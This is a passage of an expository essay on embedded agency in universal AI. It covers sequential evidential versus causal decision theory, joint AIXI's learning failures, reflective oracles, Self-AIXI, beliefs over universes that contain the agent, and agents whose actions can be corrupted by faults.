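An agent can treat its actions and percepts as one sequence, with each hypothesis assigning probabilities to both. Its actions then become evidence about which hypothesis is true. For example, suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it presses lever B 90% of the time and B gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses B 10% of the time and B gives no reward. If the agent ignores the evidence from its action, it values B at 0.5. If it updates on pressing B, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90% and it values B at 0.9. If the two rewards were swapped, it would value B at only 0.1 after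 updating.

### Updating on an action or intervening on it

Philosophers have mostly discussed evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) for single choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The model includes a hidden state s, which holds information about the agent that the agent can't access. This state can influence both what the agent does and what happens to it, as the cosmic ray does in Eve's case.

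An agent that updates on its next action predicts the next percept with

μ(e | h, a) = Σ_s μ(s | h, a)·μ(e | s, h, a),

while an agent that intervenes on the action uses

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σ_s μ(s | h)·μ(e | s, h, a).

The formulas differ only in the probability of the hidden state. Both agents treat their past actions as evidence about that state, since those actions are part of h, but only the evidential agent also treats the action it is considering as evidence.

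Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between evidential and causal agents with a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite attracts its hosts to cats. Petting a kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy agents 20% of the time. The evidential agent therefore estimates an 80% chance that it is infected if it pets the kitten and 20% if it doesn't. Petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth −2, so the agent doesn't pet the kitten. The causal agent estimates a 50% chance of infection either way, so petting is worth −4, not petting is worth −5, and it pets the kitten.

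When an agent makes several decisions, EDT splits into two theories, depending on whether the agent updates only on its next action or on its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Suppose that before it knows whether it will meet a kitten, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that updates on its whole policy notes that it wouldn't pet a kitten, becomes more confident that it is healthy, and doesn't pay the doctor. An agent that updates only on its next action has learned nothing about its health yet, so it pays. CDT doesn't split this way, because interventions provide no evidence, however many the agent plans.

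One might expect an agent that updates on its whole policy to make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains. Everitt and colleagues rule out most such plans by allowing only those the agent would still want to carry out once it was raining.

They also extend Newcomb's problem in two ways. In the first, the agent can pay $300,000 beforehand for a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes, and signing changes the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the causal agent values refusing the contract and taking both boxes at $501,000. It values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, so it signs. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without a contract. In the second, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The evidential agents refuse to look because they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

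| Problem | Updates on its next action | Updates on its whole policy | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| With a contract | Refuses, one box | Refuses, one box | Signs, one box |
| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Doctor, pets |

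Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, CDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and EDT in the kitten problem, so they accept neither as the final answer.

The causal agent's choice also depends on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. If "a ray has struck" is a hidden state, a causal agent in Eve's position holds its probability fixed and takes the $100. But a modeller could leave out the hidden state and write only that taking the $100 usually leads to a hospital bill, with the same probabilities for actions and payoffs. The causal agent then has nothing to hold fixed, so it takes the $1, as the evidential agent does. Everitt and colleagues consider which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state an open question.

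Their model also requires every action to have positive probability in every hidden state. This is stricter than requiring some hypothesis to give the action positive probability, but Eve can meet it and still expect to lose money by taking the $100.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict the combined sequence of actions and percepts with Solomonoff's universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses that a program can approximate from below. People usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove it. They call the agent joint AIXI. Its prediction is

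ξ_U(e | h, a) = Σ_i w_i(h, a)·ν_i(e | h, a), with w_i(h, a) = w_i·ν_i(h, a) / ξ_U(h, a).

Here w_i is the starting weight of hypothesis i, and ν_i(h, a) is the probability it gave to the whole history followed by action a. The effect of the latest action is easier to see if one writes the weight as

w_i(h, a) = w_i(h)·ν_i(a | h) / ξ_U(a | h).

When Joint AIXI considers an action that is twice as likely under a hypothesis as under the mixture, the hypothesis's weight doubles. Joint AIXI therefore reasons like Everitt and colleagues' agent that updates on its next action.

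Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and the environment returns the same bit. Adapting a 2011 result about predicting selected bits of a sequence, they show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, it assigns the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, then after a hundred of these steps the joint probability it assigned to all the environment's responses would be below 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and this joint probability goes to zero in the limit.

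AIXI can't fail in this way. One of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every response with certainty, so the probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of responses never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight. Joint AIXI lacks this lower bound because its hypotheses must predict the actions too. No program can generate the action sequence that causes the failure, so no hypothesis that describes the copying can also predict those actions with certainty.

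Normalising the mixture fixes the problem for deterministic environments. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs behind it stop producing output. The missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends. Normalisation divides each probability by the total, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that normalised joint AIXI eventually gives the correct next percept a probability close to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Without normalisation, the agent fails because it keeps expecting the sequence to stop, even though it gives less and less probability to the wrong bit.

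Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, though they leave the question open. The result also covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. If an agent presses A a thousand times, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will correctly predict the result of its first press of B.

In Wyeth and Hutter's negative result, an adversary chooses the actions, but a working joint AIXI would choose its own, so it may never produce the sequence that prevents it from learning. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

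Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that may be more natural. It uses only the same joint hypotheses' predictions of percepts given actions, and it updates the weights only on percepts. An action therefore can't make one hypothesis more probable than another. They describe this as a mixture in which CDT and EDT both get some weight but are judged by CDT's standards. This mixture would help Eve if "a ray has struck" and "no ray has struck" were separate hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covered both possibilities, its own predictions would still link taking the $100 to the ray.

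### A grain of truth

A Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the correct ones if its prior gives positive probability to the process that actually generates events, a condition called a grain of truth. Joint AIXI lacks this guarantee because it can't satisfy the condition in general. The sequence it predicts includes its own actions, and computing its best action is harder than computing any hypothesis in its prior.

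Adding the agent to its own list doesn't solve this. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first player's best policy isn't on the second player's list, the second player can add it. But this changes the second player's beliefs, and therefore its best policy, which may not be on the first player's list. Adding that policy changes the first player's best policy again, and so on. The two lists must already contain the best policies for players who use those lists.

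Researchers at MIRI found a way to construct such lists with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than a given number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. To avoid contradictions, it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals that number. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1. The oracle can be consistent only by answering yes half the time, which makes the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly one half.

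An agent whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle can itself be such a program. Reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction applies Solomonoff's method to these programs, and reflective AIXI uses the corresponding class of environments. These environments can include other reflective AIXI agents, and the agent's own behaviour is no longer too complex for it to describe. A program can approximate at least one reflective oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though it may not be possible to know when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach may be underappreciated, because it gives a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI. Its main weakness is that it still assumes an agent with unlimited computing power.

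Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour but keeps this prediction separate from its model of the environment. It has one weighted mixture of environments and another of policies that it might be running. For each available action, it estimates the reward from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Because its history contains many such choices, it can learn to predict that it will keep improving its behaviour in the same way.

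Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, which plans its whole future. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is on its list of possible policies, but Catt and colleagues didn't prove that a suitable list exists. In 2025, two groups showed that reflective oracles can supply one. Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as independent, so its actions change its beliefs about itself but not about the levers.

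### Beliefs over universes that contain the agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this independence. Their agents hold beliefs over whole universes, each of which describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything around it responds. When the agent takes action a after history h, the weight of a universe λ changes to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h)·λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

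where ρ is the weighted average over all universes. The agent then updates on the percept in the usual way. Its action can therefore change its beliefs about other agents or about its surroundings.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why one might want an agent to link its beliefs about its own action to its beliefs about its twin's. Suppose an agent assigns 50% probability to a universe where both twins cooperate and 50% to one where both defect. It can then infer from its own action which universe it is in, so it cooperates, as an EDT agent does. An agent that also gives each twin a 50% chance of cooperating, but treats their actions as independent, would defect.

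Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of the link by comparing a universe's weight with what it would be if the agent's policy π and its environment ν were independent:

S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π)·w(ν))].

Linked beliefs give the universe where both twins cooperate a weight of 0.5, while independent beliefs give it 0.25. The log ratio of these weights is log(0.5/0.25), or one bit. A standard bound limits the agent's total prediction error to the negative logarithm of the true universe's weight. If both twins do cooperate, the bound is one bit for linked beliefs and two bits for independent beliefs, so the agent may learn faster by recognising that its twin resembles it. Meulemans and colleagues caution that the bounds can be loose, and that in some cases agents with linked and independent beliefs make identical predictions however strong the link is.

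Meulemans and colleagues also prove a result about implementation uncertainty. Suppose every universe gives every action and percept a nonzero probability, and the agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment. An agent that plans its whole future optimally then behaves exactly like a dualistic agent, and its uncertainty about its own policy has no effect on what it does. Uncertainty about its code changes such an agent's choices only if it believes that different programs tend to occur in different environments. They also prove that a prior that favours short descriptions always contains some correlation of this kind, because a universe that reuses one program for several agents is simpler to describe.

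Their agents evaluate an action by conditioning on it, as EDT does, rather than intervening on it. Meulemans and colleagues use conditioning because it makes cooperation between similar agents possible, and because current AI models trained to predict sequences also estimate conditional probabilities. But conditioning requires every action to have positive probability, so they assume that ρ gives positive probability to every possible history. They call this a "grain of uncertainty", and one way to provide it is to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

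If ρ also has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the true universe, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the correct ones. Meulemans and colleagues construct such priors using either reflective oracles or a new predictor that can consistently model universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

Meulemans and colleagues then consider interactions between several such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including itself and how its behaviour is linked to that of others. They prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games. Converging to an embedded equilibrium, where each policy is best given the true links between the agents, requires additional conditions. Even then,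 one has to specify what the other agents would do if one agent changed its behaviour. Classical game theory assumes that they would carry on as before, but an agent's twin would change its behaviour too.

### Actions the agent never takes

The convergence theorem doesn't require the agent to explore. It concerns the histories that the true universe produces, and if the agent never presses B, none of those histories includes a press of B. Two environments that differ only in the reward for pressing B then generate the same universe. An agent can therefore give most of its weight to the true universe without any correct belief about B.

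An invented example satisfies both conditions. In reality, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 each round and lever B gives a reward of 1. The agent considers three universes.

| Universe | Starting weight | What the agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.9 | Always presses A | 0.5 a round |
| Faulty | 0.099999 | Presses A, but a fault makes it press B in 1% of rounds | 0.5 a round until it presses B, then nothing ever again |
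| Random | 0.000001 | Presses either lever with equal probability | 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability |

If the agent presses B in the first round, it can't be in the steady universe. The faulty universe is then about 2,000 times as probable as the random one, so pressing B is worth only about 0.00025 a round. The agent therefore presses A in every round, which makes the steady universe the true one. This gives the agent a grain of truth with a weight of 0.9, and the random universe provides the grain of uncertainty.

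As the theorem guarantees, the agent's predictions keep improving. After 1,000 rounds, it gives the faulty universe a probability of only about 1 in 200,000 and is almost certain that it will press A again. But its estimate for B doesn't improve. A long run of A presses that each yield 0.5 is much less likely in the random universe than in the faulty one, so the random universe loses weight much faster, and a press of B becomes even stronger evidence of a fault. The agent would try B if it gave more weight to a universe where it pressed B as often as in the faulty one and B yielded 1. But as with a dogmatic prior, pressing A can't change the ratio between the weights of those two universes.

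This agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything it sees. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' description of a subjective embedded equilibrium, applied to a single agent, so such an equilibrium can contain a spurious counterfactual. They remark that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in, and "end up living" in one with high reward. In this example, the agent gets half the reward it could have had, because its list of universes doesn't include the one where it always presses B.

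They note that beliefs over universes could matter more for agents that use their uncertainty to explore, for example by Thompson sampling. In the example, though, sampling the true universe gives the agent no reason to press B, because that universe contains no information about the reward B would give. A dualistic agent that sampled the true environment would learn that B gives a reward of 1. A grain of truth about the universe is therefore weaker than one about the environment for an agent that needs to evaluate actions it doesn't take.

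A grain of truth doesn't help Eve either. If she takes the $100 only after a cosmic ray hits her, her low estimate of the value of taking it is the correct conditional expectation, so better learning only confirms it.

### When the world can change the agent

AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an environment containing an agent might modify the agent's algorithm, so that the agent departs from its plan. They set such cases aside by assuming that the agent's model is accurate in every way that matters to the agent.

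Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). In the paper's most extreme model, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. The process that changes the rest of the tape can therefore change the agent's code and memory too. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it makes a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about what an agent is.

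A universe, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, gives probabilities for the agent's actions, so it can also include hardware faults. However, an agent that plans its whole future optimally doesn't use those probabilities. It replaces its predictions of its own behaviour with the policy it is evaluating and assumes it will follow that policy exactly.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut of ten steps along a cliff edge. It gains 1 unit of utility by taking the shortcut and loses 20 if it falls, and it knows from experience that each step has a 1% chance of going over the edge. Its chance of falling is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, for an expected loss of about 1.9, so it should take the longer path. But if it plans its whole route optimally and counts each movement of its leg as an action, it plans ten safe steps, ignores the risk, and takes the shortcut, even though it can predict its slips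 accurately.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own actions after that. A robot that plans one step ahead would expect to slip at the usual rate on the other nine steps. If it expected to stay on the shortcut once it started, it would estimate an 8.6% chance of falling during those steps, for an average loss of about 1.7, so it would take the longer path.

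A designer could also count only the commands to the leg as actions and treat slips as events in the environment. The robot's plans would then account for slips, just as Eve's did when she compared intentions. But this puts the leg outside the agent, and it doesn't cover a fault in the processor that chooses the commands.
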